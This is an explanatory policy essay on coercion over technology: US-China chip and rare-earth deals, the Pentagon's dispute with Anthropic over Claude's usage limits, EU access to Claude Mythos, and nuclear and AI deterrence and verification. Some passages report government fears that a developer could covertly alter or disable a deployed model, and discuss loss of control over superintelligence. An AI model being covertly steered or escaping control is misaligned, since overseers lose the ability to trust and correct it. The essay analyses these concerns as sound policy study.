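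The sales then also needed Beijing's approval. Chinese officials told some companies that they would approve purchases only in special circumstances, such as university research, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026). The officials considered requiring buyers to purchase Chinese chips as well. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* (2026) also reports a concern that someone might tamper with the chips as they pass through the United States.

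| Date | American permission | Sales and deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Some H20 sales | In September, Beijing told its largest technology companies to stop buying Nvidia's AI chips |
| May 2026 | Ten companies cleared to buy H200s | No deliveries yet |
| Quarter to 26 July 2026 | Unchanged | H200 sales to China below 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue |
| Quarter to 25 October 2026 | Unchanged | $2.4 billion in sales of the H200 and related chips |
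| 17 November 2026 | Unchanged | Nvidia says it has stopped shipping |

The $2.4 billion does not show how many chips Chinese companies could use. Around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, and several large internet companies had each received only about 10,000. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, gave no reason for stopping the shipments. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, said that China had largely refused the chips even before the shipments stopped (The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026)).

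The H200 decision is therefore hard to see as a concession China extracted with its rare earths. Trump presented it as an agreement with Xi, but Nvidia had lobbied for it for months, and China then blocked most of the chips. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* gives another explanation, that American officials had concluded the ban was helping Chinese chipmakers and hoped that selling older Nvidia chips would slow them down.

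### What happened when the year ended

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November, and they expected to meet again in Miami in December. The meetings prolonged the truce without turning it into a permanent agreement. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced on 23 September that the truce would run until 10 January 2027 instead of expiring on 10 November. China formally extended its suspension of the October 2025 controls on 9 November, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026).

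The ban on gallium, germanium and antimony had its own deadline. On 24 November China extended its suspension of the ban by two months, to 27 January. The analyst Bonnie Glaser told Voice of America, in *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), that China had not dismantled its system of controls. Exporters still need licences, and China still forbids sales to the American military.

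Both governments also kept adding pressure outside the terms of the truce. On 16 November the United States moved to stop Chinese companies from renting large amounts of computing power on restricted chips in other countries. The rule requires a licence to supply data centres that would give these companies computing power above a threshold, which The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) estimates is equivalent to about 750 H200 chips. China promised countermeasures. On 25 November Washington announced plans for a new 20 percent tariff on Chinese goods.

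The truce had survived its first deadline, but nobody can yet judge its durability, because neither government has withdrawn the threats that produced it.

### Why Japan yielded more than China

| | United States and Japan, 1986–96 | United States and China, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence | Japan relied on the American market and alliance; American computer makers relied on Japanese memory chips | China lacked equally advanced chips; American industry relied on Chinese rare earths |
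| Mutual leverage | Japan barely used its own | Each government answered new controls with more |
| Measurable terms | A 20% share, which the two sides counted differently | Farm purchases, and export licences whose delays are hard to judge |
| Substitution | South Korean firms entered the memory market | Chinese AI chips, and a search for other sources of rare earths |

Japan could have hurt the United States, since its companies made about 90 percent of the memory chips that the price floor covered. American buyers suspected these companies of withholding supplies in 1988 as revenge, but Irwin thinks they were more likely serving their oldest customers first during a shortage. China deliberately used its position in rare earths, and within weeks of announcing the October controls it had persuaded the United States to suspend the ownership rule.

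Measurable terms made breaches easier to identify in both disputes, but they did not settle what each side owed. The 20 percent figure gave Washington a reason for sanctions, although Japan denied promising it. In September 2026 Bessent said China was buying the 25 million tonnes of soybeans it had promised but falling short on other farm goods. Rare-earth licences are harder to check because an official can take a month longer over each application, and the other government cannot easily tell whether this is a breach or ordinary bureaucracy.

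### How pressure wears out

In the example at the start, the target gave in because it would have lost 48 by holding out and only 30 by complying. Suppose it then spends the truce developing substitutes. If the coercer withholds the same goods again, the target might lose 8 in the first year and replace half of the remaining shortfall each year, for a total loss of 16. Because this is less than the 30 it would lose by complying, it would now refuse the demand it accepted before. The target learned where it was vulnerable when it was first coerced, and its companies now have a reason to invest.

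Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell from 95 percent to almost nothing within a few years. American controls and Beijing's decision to favour domestic chips both contributed. The controls had encouraged companies such as Huawei to develop their own AI chips, and when Washington relaxed the controls, Beijing protected the new industry by keeping American chips out. Offering to sell the H200 did not restore the dependence that had given the United States its leverage.

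Substitutes can also come from a third country. The 1986 agreement raised the price of memory chips, which helped South Korean companies enter the business sooner. Samsung had overtaken Toshiba as the largest producer by the time Irwin wrote, and most of the American firms that had left the memory business never returned.

China faces the same risk with rare earths. Manufacturers can use each suspension to build up stocks and find other suppliers, and American officials have urged other governments to reduce their reliance on China. Wu Xinbo, a former adviser to China's foreign ministry, said in September 2026 that the United States could not become independent of Chinese supplies in two months, according to Finance.ua's *США та Китай продовжили торговельне перемир’я до 2027 року* (2026). That is surely true, but new mines and processing plants could reduce American dependence over several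 years. Renewed Chinese exports may slow their construction by making the new plants less profitable.

Substitution has limits, as Huawei's chips still trail Nvidia's. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that the November rule on rented computing "sets everyone back in China". *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* (The Indian Express, 2026) describes a study that found numerical patterns in Chinese AI models suggesting that their developers had trained them on banned Nvidia chips. If so, some Chinese companies were still working hard to get American technology while their government was rejecting the permitted chips.

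## Governments seeking access to Anthropic's models in 2026

In 2026, Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, had to deal with more than one government over access to its models. The US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose and punished the company when it refused. The European Union spent five months negotiating for access to Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software.

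### How a company differs from a state

A government can use its own law to fine a company, ban it or order it to supply goods, powers it doesn't have over another state. But the same law restrains the government, and the company can sue, whereas Korea had no court in which to challenge Kuroda's warships in 1876.

A company also depends on customers, who may leave because they fear the government's displeasure, even if no penalty applies to them. The company may need another government's permission to sell, so a foreign government can win its agreement and still not get the product.

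### Four kinds of access

Access to use a model means giving it tasks and acting on its answers, within the supplier's terms. Access to test it means probing what it can do and where it fails. Access to inspect the developer means examining its records and safeguards and talking to its staff, which can reveal things that no test of the finished model would.

The fourth kind is possession of the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. Anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model without the developer. With enough skill, they can also retrain it to do things the developer taught it to refuse.

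### The Pentagon's demand

The fullest account of the American dispute is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national-security customers. By January 2026 its terms allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon did not treat these limits as a security risk when it gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, or when it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025.

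In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing Claude's use on a new military platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that the law had not anticipated the surveillance AI would make possible. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Although Anthropic would not sign, it kept negotiating, and Amodei exchanged drafts with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, from December to March.

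On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from the Pentagon, its partners and other agencies. Alternatively, he said, he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions. The Act lets the government direct private companies to supply what national defence requires.

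The two threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Claude was too dangerous for military systems and the other that it was essential to them. Invoking the Defense Production Act would also have had the weakness that Schelling saw in brute force. An order might have secured the existing model, but the Pentagon would still have needed willing engineers to build the next one.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during that period. Just over an hour later, Hegseth ordered the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, including business unrelated to the military. He made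 the designation formal on 3 March under two laws.

The bargaining continued anyway. On 4 March Michael sent Amodei revised contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### The arguments in court

The Pentagon's case rested mainly on a four-page memorandum by Michael. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the armed forces would be relying on a "black box controlled by a hostile party". He also accused the company of wanting a role in approving operations. In a later declaration, he explained that Anthropic's leaders had said at a December meeting that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to either prohibition.

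Michael's other evidence was that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), media reports that Anthropic placed in the record identified the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the ban that Anthropic did not object to that use.

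Anthropic answered that it could not do what Michael feared. Once the Pentagon or a contractor has deployed a Claude model, the company cannot alter it, shut it down or see what users ask it. The model does not change on its own, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before approving it. Anthropic said it had no technical means of enforcing its usage policy on military users, so only the contract bound the Pentagon to the two prohibitions.

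The government produced no evidence against this and stopped relying on the claim that Anthropic had a back door into deployed models. It argued instead that Anthropic might secretly train its views into a future model before delivering it. Any buyer of an AI model faces a similar risk, because nobody can fully determine what a model has learned in training, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other companies' models. Its remaining claim was that it could not trust Anthropic in particular.

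The Pentagon also had a practical concern that did not depend on sabotage. An officer planning an operation needs to know beforehand whether a tool will do the job, rather than having to call the supplier for permission. Thayer (2026), writing for a think tank that supported the Pentagon, argues similarly in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that courts should give more weight to the uncertainty created when a vendor keeps control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a good reason to choose another supplier, but a weaker reason to forbid a contractor to use Claude in work unrelated to the military.

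### Two laws and two results

Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts, one for each law. On 26 March Judge Lin blocked the presidential order, Hegseth's ban and the designation before her while the case continued. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the other designation. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court's reasoning. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having courts manage how the military obtained AI during a war.

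Lin gave her final judgment on 27 August. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Hegseth had misused the law, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. She stressed that the Pentagon could buy its AI from anyone it liked, but objected to the much wider penalties.

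A week later, on 3 September, Michael announced that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk". Lin had ruled on only one of the two designations, and the D.C. Circuit had left the other in force, so the announcement did not necessarily defy the judgment. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026) nevertheless presents it as a contradiction of that judgment.

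On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld that second designation by two votes to one, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. This law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulating it, whatever Anthropic's motive. He said he had "no reason to doubt" the company's "noble intentions", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

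The different wording of the two laws can explain why one designation fell and the other survived, but not why the courts disagreed about the government's motive. Lin concluded that the Pentagon had acted because of what Anthropic said in public. The D.C. Circuit majority saw no causal connection and attributed the designation to the failed contract talks. Lin's evidence on this point is substantial. Michael's memorandum listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons for the higher risk, and nobody at the Pentagon had mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public. But the public dispute and the breakdown of the talks happened in the same weeks, so their effects are hard to separate.

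The majority's reading of "manipulate" could also apply well beyond AI. In *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a logistics company would become a supply-chain risk by refusing to send unprotected staff into a war zone. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) argues that the judges relied on a dictionary even though Congress's words described a different kind of threat.

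On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Such requests usually fail, but Morse thinks this one will probably succeed because the court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). The two sides had announced no settlement by early December.

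Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer observes that the government had to win only once. That can lead a company to give in when it would otherwise resist. Suppose a company would lose 30 by giving in and 50 from a ban, and has a 60 percent chance of overturning the ban in court. Its expected loss from refusing is 0.4 × 50 = 20, so it refuses. If the government imposes the same ban under two laws, and the company has an independent 60 percent chance against each, its chance of overturning both is only 36 percent. Its expected loss from refusing rises to 0.64 × 50 = 32, so it gives in.

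The surviving designation is much narrower in practice than the original ban. It keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's systems and out of contractors' work for the Pentagon, but other agencies may use it, as may contractors in unrelated business. The litigation reduced the damage considerably, even though Anthropic lost one of the cases.

### Why Anthropic did not sign

Anthropic estimated that the full ban could cost it 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients, and reduce its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers contacted it with concerns. But most of its revenue evidently came from elsewhere. Its shares opened well above their $83 offer price on 19 November, their first day of trading, and closed at $97.17, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

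The Pentagon could carry out its threat with little harm to itself because it had other suppliers. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. Having alternatives made the threat believable, but it also meant the Pentagon could manage without an agreement with Anthropic and had less reason to improve its offer.

Anthropic may also have been unable to end the pressure by complying. Government lawyers told Lin that the Pentagon feared secret changes to Claude "regardless of DoW's contractual rights". She took this as a concession that Anthropic could not have escaped punishment by accepting the terms on 27 February. If she was right, the threat lacked the assurance that a compellent threat needs, which is that the target can avoid punishment by complying. But Michael's friendly email of 4 March suggests that a signature might still have satisfied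 him.

The rest of the government did not apply the same pressure. In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, and according to news reports in the court record, the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use it. The military itself kept using Anthropic's models in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, according to a CNBC report that Freedom Bunker repeats.

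On 20 November Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk, because its terms ruled out weapons development and "battlefield management". But RedState, a site sympathetic to the Pentagon's side, lists weapons development among the uses Anthropic allows. Michael may have been describing the company's ordinary commercial terms, or overstating what its ban on autonomous weapons covers.

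The pressure did not compel Anthropic to drop either prohibition, but it may have deterred other companies. In January Hegseth had ordered every Pentagon contract for AI services to include an "any lawful use" clause. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment, and 38 people working at major AI companies warned that the case would discourage professional debate about the technology. Nobody has shown that another developer dropped a condition because of what happened to Anthropic, though a company that decided to keep quiet would have little reason to say so.

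### The European Union's requests for Mythos

Anthropic announced Mythos in April and restricted it to selected organisations because its ability to find security flaws can help attackers as well as defenders. Members of Anthropic's Project Glasswing, mostly American companies, used the model to find and repair flaws in their own systems. Britain's AI Security Institute had tested it before release. The EU had no access and began asking for it.

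In late May, officials from the European Commission, the EU's executive, went to San Francisco to negotiate joining Project Glasswing. Anthropic offered access to the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, but the terms were still unsettled on 1 June, according to Mediafax's *Anthropic oferă UE acces la Mythos*, which draws on the Financial Times. One issue was how much access Anthropic might gain to European systems while Europeans used Mythos. An agency that uses an outside company's model to examine its own networks may reveal their weaknesses to that company.

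On 12 June the American government issued an order restricting foreign access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, another of Anthropic's most capable models. Anthropic disabled both models worldwide, so American customers lost them too. *Read the Emails Revealing How Anthropic’s Pentagon Relationship Fell Apart* (Ramkumar, Somerville and Esteban, 2026) reports that the company resolved this dispute with the administration on 30 June. The government eased the restrictions, but foreign institutions still did not know whether they would get Mythos.

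On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA had received Mythos 5 and was testing it. Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) calls this a partial achievement, because ENISA would not get the newer Mythos 5.1. A person familiar with the matter said that the British institute had not received it either, so the limit was apparently not aimed at the EU. ENISA was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

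The American order explains only part of the delay. ENISA gained access more than two months after that dispute ended, and Bloomberg describes months of argument over the type and scope of that access.

### The Commission's powers from 2 August

On 2 August 2026, during these talks, the EU gained a means of pressure when the Commission became able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models. The Commission can demand documents from a developer and evaluate a model itself, if necessary with access to the source code. It can also restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market, and fine its developer up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

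There is little evidence that the Commission's enforcement powers led Anthropic to give ENISA Mythos 5. ENISA received the model less than six weeks after those powers took effect, but Anthropic had made its offer in May, more than two months before the Commission could fine anyone, and the EU is not known to have threatened enforcement to get the model.

The powers were also poorly suited to the purpose. The Commission can use them to check whether a developer is obeying the Act, but they don't entitle ENISA to use a model to search European networks for flaws. The Act's duties apply to models placed on the European market, so a developer that found them too burdensome could keep its most capable model out of Europe, leaving the EU with less access than before. Anthropic's other sales in Europe give the Commission some leverage over the company, but that leverage is more useful for regulating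 those sales than for gaining access to a model Anthropic withholds.

### What each government obtained

| Kind of access | The Pentagon | The European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Using the model | Had it with two prohibitions, demanded it without them, then excluded Claude | Sought it through Project Glasswing; none confirmed by September |
| Testing the model | Tested each Claude model before deploying it | ENISA tests Mythos 5 but not Mythos 5.1 |
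| Inspecting the developer | Vetted Anthropic for its security clearance | Legal powers since 2 August |
| Holding the weights | Had deployed copies that Anthropic could not alter | Not known to have asked |

The Pentagon's arrangement was almost equivalent to having the weights, because Anthropic could not access the deployed copies of Claude or switch them off. Nothing in Lin's judgment suggests, however, that the Pentagon could retrain them. Anthropic could have refused to supply new models. Because it replaces Claude models instead of updating them, the Pentagon's copies would then have fallen further behind with each release. Instead, the government ended the arrangement and ordered Anthropic to keep providing its services for up to six months during the phase-out.

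ENISA's access is much easier to revoke than the Commission's powers of inspection, which rest on European law that neither Anthropic nor the American government can repeal. Anthropic can presumably withdraw ENISA's access, and the American government can order the company to, as it showed in June, so the EU could lose the model even if it did everything Anthropic asked. The Commission's powers let the EU examine a developer but don't guarantee it access to that developer's best model.

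The American government has been seeking a weaker kind of inspection by agreement. On 3 December officials met Anthropic and five other companies that had signed the administration's voluntary AI accord. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December to monitor the safety of their models, and to aim for an independent board committee to review compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company will choose and pay its own auditor. The accord has no legal force, so a company can end the arrangement without breaking the law.

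## Threats against a rival state's AI projects

The Pentagon and the European Commission had legal powers over Anthropic that neither the United States nor China has over the other's AI developers. If either country wanted the other to limit its AI projects or admit inspectors, it would have to persuade, trade or threaten. The nearest precedent is from 1946, when the United States was the only country with atomic bombs and proposed putting the technology under international control.

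### The Baruch Plan and Russell's proposal

The financier Bernard Baruch presented the American plan to a new United Nations commission on 14 June 1946. An international authority would own or manage the world's uranium mines and every plant that could make bomb material, and its inspectors could search for secret mines and plants. Violators would face penalties that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would stop making bombs and give up those it had only after the controls were working.

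Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Governments would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, and the Soviet Union would keep its veto. In December the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the vote was not binding. In 1947 Moscow offered periodic inspections of declared plants, which Washington thought far too weak. The two sides were still deadlocked when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb on 29 August 1949.

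The British philosopher Bertrand Russell had wanted the United States to press much harder. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in October 1946, he proposed that the Americans and their allies form an international government and invite Russia to join. If it refused, they should apply pressure, even at the risk of war. He expected Russia to give way, and thought war was likely sooner or later if it did not. In a 1959 BBC interview, he confirmed that he had been prepared for an actual war, because a government cannot threaten one unless it is ready to have its bluff called.

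Russell's reasoning resembles Powell's later model of the commitment problem, but in that model a state gains by fighting immediately only if the war would destroy less than the state would lose from the shift in power. A war in 1946 could have devastated Europe for the second time in a decade.

### Why the American monopoly did not produce an agreement

The United States attached no threat to the Baruch Plan, so the plan's rejection is not an example of failed compellence and does not show that Russell was wrong. Under the earlier model of the target's choice, however, a threat would probably have failed.

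The nuclear monopoly made American military power look more overwhelming than it was. The United States had about nine bombs in mid-1946 and was rapidly sending its soldiers home, while the Soviet army could have answered an attack by advancing into Western Europe. Stalin could see the demobilisation, though he did not know the size of the American stockpile.

Stalin would also have given up a lot by complying. Foreign inspectors would have travelled around a country that hid almost everything, including how badly the war had weakened it, and a body in which Western governments had most of the votes would have controlled part of its industry. The assurance he was offered was also weak, because the United States would have kept its bombs through the transition and its knowledge of how to make them afterwards. Seventeen days after Baruch's speech, the Americans tested a bomb at Bikini Atoll.

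Delay favoured the Soviet Union. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build an atomic bomb, and spies had given his scientists the design of the American plutonium bomb. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, but in September the CIA still thought 1953 the most likely date for one. The US government learned of the test only because an aircraft had collected radioactive dust over the Pacific. A threat to act before the Soviet Union got the bomb would therefore have been hard to time.

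Softer terms might not have worked either, since Stalin probably wanted a bomb whatever the plan offered. The Soviet Union first allowed American inspectors into its nuclear missile bases under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987. By then both countries had thousands of warheads, the inspections were mutual, and Mikhail Gorbachev wanted to spend less on the arms race.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

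In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, apply Cold War reasoning to superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans in nearly every field. They argue that a rival's project to build it would threaten a state's survival, because the rival might lose control of the system or use it to dominate everyone else. They expect states to disable such a project before it succeeds, and because everyone anticipates this, they think nobody will make an open bid for dominance. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

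The name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) echoes mutual assured destruction, in which a nuclear power deters an attack by threatening to retaliate afterwards. Under MAIM, a state instead threatens to sabotage a rival's AI project before it succeeds. The state must learn of the project in time and be able to stop it, and its rival must believe that it would try. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a similar "Threat of Sabotage" arrangement that may arise by default, and also concludes that each side needs enough visibility into the other's projects and enough capability to sabotage them.

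Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think deterrence of this kind will arise naturally but that governments will have to maintain it. They want rivals to tell each other which responses they would consider and in what order, so that neither mistakes a limited act for the start of a war. They also want new data centres to be built far from cities, and governments to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary commercial ones. AI inspectors could eventually help by confirming that a developer was keeping to agreed limits without revealing its code to the other side.

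Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a theory of deterrence, and it could succeed without either country signing an agreement or admitting inspectors. Inspections would require compellence, because the rival would have to open its buildings and explain its records. Sabotage can delay a project, but as Schelling said of brute force, it can't produce collaboration.

The threat might still lead a government to invite inspectors into its ordinary data centres to show that nothing dangerous was happening there. But the rival would learn from the same visit exactly what to attack if relations got worse. Iran's reluctance to reveal the location of its Isfahan enrichment plant shows how strong this concern can be once bombing has begun.

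*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists precedents for sabotage: American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme, Allied operations against German nuclear research in the Second World War, and American interference with North Korea's weapons. None of these targets had nuclear weapons able to reach the United States at the time, and Germany was already at war with the saboteurs. These precedents are good evidence that states will sabotage a technology they fear, but poor evidence about how the United States and China would treat each other.

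### Objections and replies

The most developed criticism comes from AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest commentary that accepts the general idea of MAIM but doubts that either country could follow the other's progress well enough. Governments can count chips and data centres, but a better algorithm may matter as much as another data centre. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which it had developed far more cheaply than comparable American models, and senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them. A breakthrough might also come faster than an intelligence agency could report it, or at one of many scattered sites. Spies who can follow a rival's progress can often steal its methods too, which would speed up the race.

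Mistakes are possible in both directions. A government might take a stock of chips for a secret project when the buyer was planning a national cloud service, or it might overlook a new model design until the other side had won. A simple rule shows how hard it is to avoid both errors. If an attack would certainly work, a frightened government should attack when

probability that the project is dangerous × harm if it succeeds > cost of attacking

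Suppose a dangerous project would do a government 100 units of harm, and attacking the project would do it 20. The government should attack once it thinks the project is more than 20 percent likely to be dangerous. If it attacks whenever its estimate reaches 25 percent, and its estimates are accurate, three out of four attacks will hit harmless projects. If it expects retaliation that raises the harm from attacking to 60, it will wait until the probability passes 60 percent, which may be too late. The numbers are illustrative, but the tradeoff between attacking harmless projects and waiting too long is general. Sabotage that is easy to deny and does the attacker little harm makes the threat more believable, but it also makes attacks on harmless projects more frequent.

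Hendrycks and his co-authors anticipated part of this. They argue that espionage against AI companies is relatively easy, that governments should develop ways to recognise data centres that only run consumer services, and that AI-assisted verification can help once development needs fewer chips or spreads to more places. AI Frontiers replies that those tools do not exist yet and may arrive after the dangerous thresholds have passed. This criticism of the paper's long-term plan seems right, but it is weaker in the near term, while the most capable models still need large numbers of chips in places that are hard to hide.

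Another objection is that nobody has agreed on what would justify an attack. A developer approaches superintelligence gradually, and a state that doesn't make its limit clear can't expect a rival to stop short of it. The paper's best candidate for a limit is "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems improve their successors by carrying out AI research with little human involvement. This is more specific than "a bid for dominance", but companies hand over research to AI one task at a time, and the two governments would have to decide how much automation justifies an attack. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, answering critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), argue that deterrence has never needed perfectly clear red lines. Cold War experience partly supports them, but an army crossing a border is much easier to recognise than a company gradually handing over its research to AI.

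*Against racing to AGI* (2025) prefers deterrence to a race because mutual threats would slow both sides down, but it warns that deterrence could lead to escalation. If developers made their projects very resistant to covert sabotage and cyberattacks, the only remaining threat would be a missile strike, and the situation would become dangerously unstable. *Superintelligence Strategy* treats such strikes as a last resort, and its argument implies that agreed steps of escalation and remote sites would keep the lesser options usable. It also argues that the alternative is no safer, since an American crash programme to build superintelligence first would typically end in extreme escalation.

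The comparison is fair, but it doesn't show that the threat is believable. To attack a Chinese data centre, an American president would have to risk war with a nuclear power based on an intelligence estimate. China's leaders might reasonably expect the president to wait for better evidence, and so continue their AI project.

### Agreements enforced on states outside them

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that considers superintelligence an extinction risk, published a draft treaty titled *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. A coalition led by the United States and China would stop work towards superintelligence while allowing existing AI applications to continue. Members would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ calculations, about a twentieth of what outside researchers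 estimate OpenAI used for GPT-4. They would also register and monitor any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which Nvidia introduced in 2022, and ban some kinds of research.

The draft also applies pressure to governments that don't join. Members would deny them chips and could impose sanctions. If an outsider continued a dangerous project, members could take stronger protective measures, with force as the last resort. The argument is that a single holdout could endanger everyone, including the countries that had given up the technology. The draft's authors acknowledge that governments currently lack the political will to adopt it.

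Such a coalition would have leverage over most other countries, because a few factories make nearly all the most advanced AI chips and an outsider could not quickly build its own. But this depends on both the United States and China being members. If either stayed out, the rest would face the same problem as in MAIM, and the excluded power would have a strong reason to supply other outsiders.

The argument in Goliath's Curse also applies here. A small state ordered to register its chips may worry about what the two superpowers will demand next, particularly if they keep the most capable existing models. The coalition could reduce that fear by giving members an equal right to inspect the United States and China, or a share in the benefits of permitted AI. An accession obtained by an unlawful threat of force would be void under Article 52 of the Vienna Convention, but one obtained by denying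 chips would not.

### What verification could see

A large data centre is hard to hide because it needs a power connection, cooling equipment and extensive construction. The biggest AI sites use hundreds of megawatts. Satellites can photograph the building and detect its heat. Manufacturers' and customs records help show how many chips a country has bought, though smuggling makes the count less reliable.

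These methods work much less well for smaller sites. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, and in practice a training run might achieve 40 percent of that. Reaching MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ would then take

10²⁴ ÷ (0.4 × 10¹⁵) = 2.5 billion chip-seconds, or about 29,000 chip-days

A thousand H100s could pass the limit in a month, and sixteen could pass it in about five years. The thousand chips would use about 1.5 megawatts, including cooling, which would not stand out on an industrial estate. To enforce a limit this low, a government would have to track the chips themselves from the factory onward and couldn't rely on looking for large buildings. More efficient training methods would make enforcement harder, because developers could get the same ability from fewer calculations.

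Even at a site that everyone knows about, the same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions. To tell which, inspectors would need some of the access that a developer can grant or refuse:

- Training records would show how long the chips ran and on what. An inspector could rerun a random sample of the work and check that the results match.
- The weights would allow inspectors to confirm which model the records describe and to test it, but a copy of them would also hand over the product.
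- Algorithms may be known only to a few researchers. Inspectors would have to interview staff, examine code and protect employees who report violations.

States could already check an AI agreement using satellite images, power data and chip inventories, and weapons inspectors have long experience of interviews. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) describes six ways of checking large-scale AI work, including security features inside chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and programmes for whistleblowers. It concludes that states could eventually verify compliance by combining several of these. However, many of the devices have yet to be built or tested against a state determined to cheat. Each government would also have to trust hardware that the other might have altered, a serious obstacle when Chinese officials already worry about tampering with imported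 H200 chips.

### Ships, uranium and AI

| | Ships and harbours | Uranium | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concealment | Ships are visible, and anyone afloat can measure a channel | Known plants are visible, but cylinders are easy to move | Large data centres are visible, but their work is not |
| Copying | Each ship takes months or years to build | Each kilogram has to be mined and enriched | Anyone holding the weights can copy them almost free |
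| Speed of change | A chart stays useful for years | New plants usually take months or years | A new method can spread within days |
| Mutual vulnerability | Japan and Korea could not threaten the coercer's homeland | Iran could close a strait and attack the coercers' allies and bases | The United States and China both have nuclear weapons and economic leverage |

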